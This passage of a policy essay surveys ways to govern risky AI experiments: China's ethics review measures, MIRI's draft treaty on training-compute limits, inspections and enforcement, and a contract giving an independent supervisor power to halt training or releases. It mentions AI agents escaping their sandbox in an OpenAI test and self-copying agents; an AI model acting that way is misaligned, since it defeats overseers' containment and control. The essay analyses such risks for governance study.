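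The new measures set out general, simplified and emergency review procedures, as well as one for a second review by experts, according to Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities*. Local authorities may set up centres that review projects for organisations on request, but a centre may not carry out the second review of a project it has already reviewed. Small companies could use these centres instead of keeping their own committees. The NIH draft would not give American start-ups a comparable service.

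Geopolitechs reports that a company must submit proof of ethics review when it registers an algorithm with the authorities, so a company that skips the review may be found out later. This is a useful check on products, but it would probably miss a private experiment, since registration is mainly for services offered to the public.

The penalties come largely from other laws. Under the 2023 measures, the authority responsible for an organisation can punish it for starting listed work without approval, and serious cases can go to court. China's best-known case predates the measures. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui, who had edited the genes of human embryos, to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. State media reported that he had forged his ethics approval.

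It is unclear how strictly the authorities enforce ethics review in AI. In May 2026, the industry ministry was still building the system. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the ministry started a pilot programme in provinces that host national AI zones. *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, adds that the ministry planned more than five technical standards, a database of risk cases and software for reviewers. Enforcement therefore seems to be at an early stage, though the authorities may have punished organisations without announcing it.

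### Training limits in a draft treaty

In November 2025, four members of MIRI's technical governance team published a much stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want to prevent anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task until researchers know how to make it safe, which they expect to take a long time, possibly decades. They think building such a system now would plausibly cause human extinction, and argue that even a 10% chance would justify a halt. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join.

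The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones. Because many people already have copies of larger models, the draft would also ban further training of existing models with more than 10²³ FLOP. The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the European Union's current legal threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's for frontier models.

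| Training run | FLOP | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | Free |
| Agaram 2.5B | 7.6 × 10²⁰ | Free |
| ROME's further training (estimate) | 1.4 × 10²² | Approval needed |
| Puro-2B | 1.7 × 10²² | Approval needed |
| A new model the size of Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | Approval needed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| GPT-5 (Epoch AI's speculative estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Banned |

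To get approval, a developer would have to open all its training code and data to an international technical body. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to be on site and agree in writing. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. At the prices in the first section, a run of 10²² FLOP costs between about $4,000 and $40,000, so the Tsinghua group would have needed a US inspector's written agreement to train Puro-2B, which cost less than $6,900. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests.

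Officials would enforce the limits by watching hardware. Anyone with linked chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a declared facility, open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues chose the number by working out how long such a cluster would need to reach each limit. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a low-precision format, and they assume that training uses half of that:

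10²² ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

An unmonitored group could pass the lower limit in about a week. The banned amount is a hundred times larger and would take the same group two years, which makes it impractical. Agaram's single server of eight H100s would stay outside the system. Tsinghua's 96 consumer graphics cards would probably count as more than 16 H100s and have to move into a monitored building.

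The drafters also considered which clusters governments could find. They think intelligence services could fairly easily locate a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They set the limit at a size where, by their own estimate, many clusters would be hard to find.

### Bans on research

Limits on hardware become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If 16 chips were the right limit today, regulators would need to lower it to about five after one year and two after two years, and after three years even a single chip would exceed the limit. Soon afterwards they would have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

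They therefore propose to restrict some of the research itself. The list includes methods that would greatly improve general-purpose models or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to build them, ways to train a model across scattered sites, and better AI chips. The international body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to ban. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

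A student can calculate in a minute whether a training run exceeds 10²² FLOP, but may not be able to tell whether a research idea is legal. For example, Luo's group and Karpathy made weak models cheaper to train, but someone could use the same methods on a stronger one. The international body would have to rule on such cases, and a cautious researcher would have to wait for its answer.

### Inspections and punishments

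Inspectors could use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of a developer's computations to check what the chips in the declared facilities were doing. Research is harder to observe. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing scientists, keeping records of where they work, placing auditors inside some organisations, and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to keep track of. But they also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and they accept that a small team with ordinary hardware could escape notice.

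A member country could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, which would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. However, the agreement's executive council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and the council's only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would still learn something from the refusal and could rely on its own intelligence services.

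Each government would punish its own residents in proportion to the offence. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may have to be severe, and suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A country that broke the agreement could face sanctions or have to give up its chips. As a last resort, members could attack a country's data centres with software or bombs, even if that country had never joined. This threat would be least believable against countries with nuclear weapons, which include the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

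Scher and colleagues write that their plan has no political support today, and suggest that governments begin with smaller steps such as sharing information. They also acknowledge that the plan would sacrifice useful technology, impose costs on industry, give up America's lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Nobody knows how much training is dangerous, so the limits are a cautious guess. The plan also depends on advanced AI continuing to need large numbers of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues think it would work technically if governments adopted it now, but might not if methods changed first.

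The draft treaty would do little about most of the experiments described earlier, because it was written with a different concern in mind. Its training limits would not have stopped GPT-4chan or the Toronto worm, yet it would require inspectors to be present for Puro-2B, a harmless small model.

### A contract before a law

AI companies could give an outsider the power to refuse without waiting for a treaty. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that the largest companies first publish who inside each company can stop a training run or a release, and who answers for the decision to go ahead. They would then sign a contract giving an independent supervisor the power to stop certain actions. Legislation would follow. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may have a stake in the idea.

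The supervisor's staff would work inside the company with an employee's access, but a fund supported by all the participating companies would pay them. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. The supervisor could stop the company from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside their sandbox. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to nineteenth-century New York, where banks let their shared clearing house inspect them and expel those that failed, long before the law required supervision.

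OpenAI's case suggests a gap in the list of actions. The company never decided to let its agents out of their sandbox, so a supervisor had no such decision to stop. Its mistake was to resume a test after a serious breach. A good contract would therefore also require the supervisor's consent before a company restarts an experiment that has escaped containment.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a contract is weakest when it matters most, because a company facing an expensive halt to its work could withdraw, reorganise or move the work to another country. They suggest that investors, insurers, customers and cloud providers refuse to deal with companies that have no supervisor. Most of this would barely affect small groups, but many of them rent their processors, and cloud contracts already forbid some uses. A provider could ask for evidence of outside review before letting a customer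 run a self-copying agent. It could not stop someone from running one on a graphics card at home, and Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that once a model's weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

### Arguments for and against prior approval

Penalties work best when the person responsible can repair the harm or pay for it. A fine can't recover the copies of a published model, and people harmed by a fraud or an escaped agent may never learn which experiment was responsible. Researchers also tend to judge their own projects leniently. The Zurich group thought its study was low-risk, and OpenAI's staff thought their test could continue. A reviewer might also have been wrong, but would have had less reason to want the work to go ahead.

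Requiring permission also gives officials power over ideas, which they may use for purposes other than safety. CSET's introduction to the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a 2025 draft of the Chinese rules, describes committees that must confirm that a technology does not undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". A democracy could misuse this power in subtler ways, for instance by delaying research that embarrassed a government department. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but say their ban would be narrow. They cite a 1946 American law that makes some nuclear information secret from the moment someone thinks of it. But such rules are legally doubtful. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme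 Court never decided whether the law violates free speech. Requiring approval for a specific action, such as connecting a self-copying program to the internet, would interfere much less with research than banning the publication of a method.

Requiring permission would burden small teams more than large companies. A large company can hire people to fill in forms, while Agaram's three makers would have had to do it themselves, perhaps for months, to get permission for a harmless model. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that lighter rules for less capable models and shared review services would narrow this gap but not close it. NIH's single-member approvals and China's simplified procedure are also meant to lighten the burden. They help only if reviewers answer quickly, so a committee should have a deadline, after which a low-risk project could go ahead.

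Strict rules might also strengthen the companies that already lead. Under MIRI's draft, they could keep running the large models they had already trained, while nobody could legally train a new rival of that size. Scher and colleagues answer that the present race is worse, because it may leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a fair reply if superintelligence is close. If it is far away, the treaty would mainly protect today's companies from competition, though it would also limit how much they could improve their own models. A permission scheme for small experiments would protect these companies less, as long as they also had to apply for permission and did not write the rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues also insist on this condition.

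Some researchers would leave the country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which is why they want a global agreement. Small experiments are even easier to move, since Palisade Research rented machines in four countries for a single test. Other researchers would stay and keep quiet about their work, so nobody could learn from their accidents. But most scientists want to publish and keep their jobs, so even a national rule would change what respectable laboratories do. The rule would lose much of its value if it made those laboratories hide their mistakes. Of all the schemes, NIH's handles this problem best, by keeping reports of near misses confidential.
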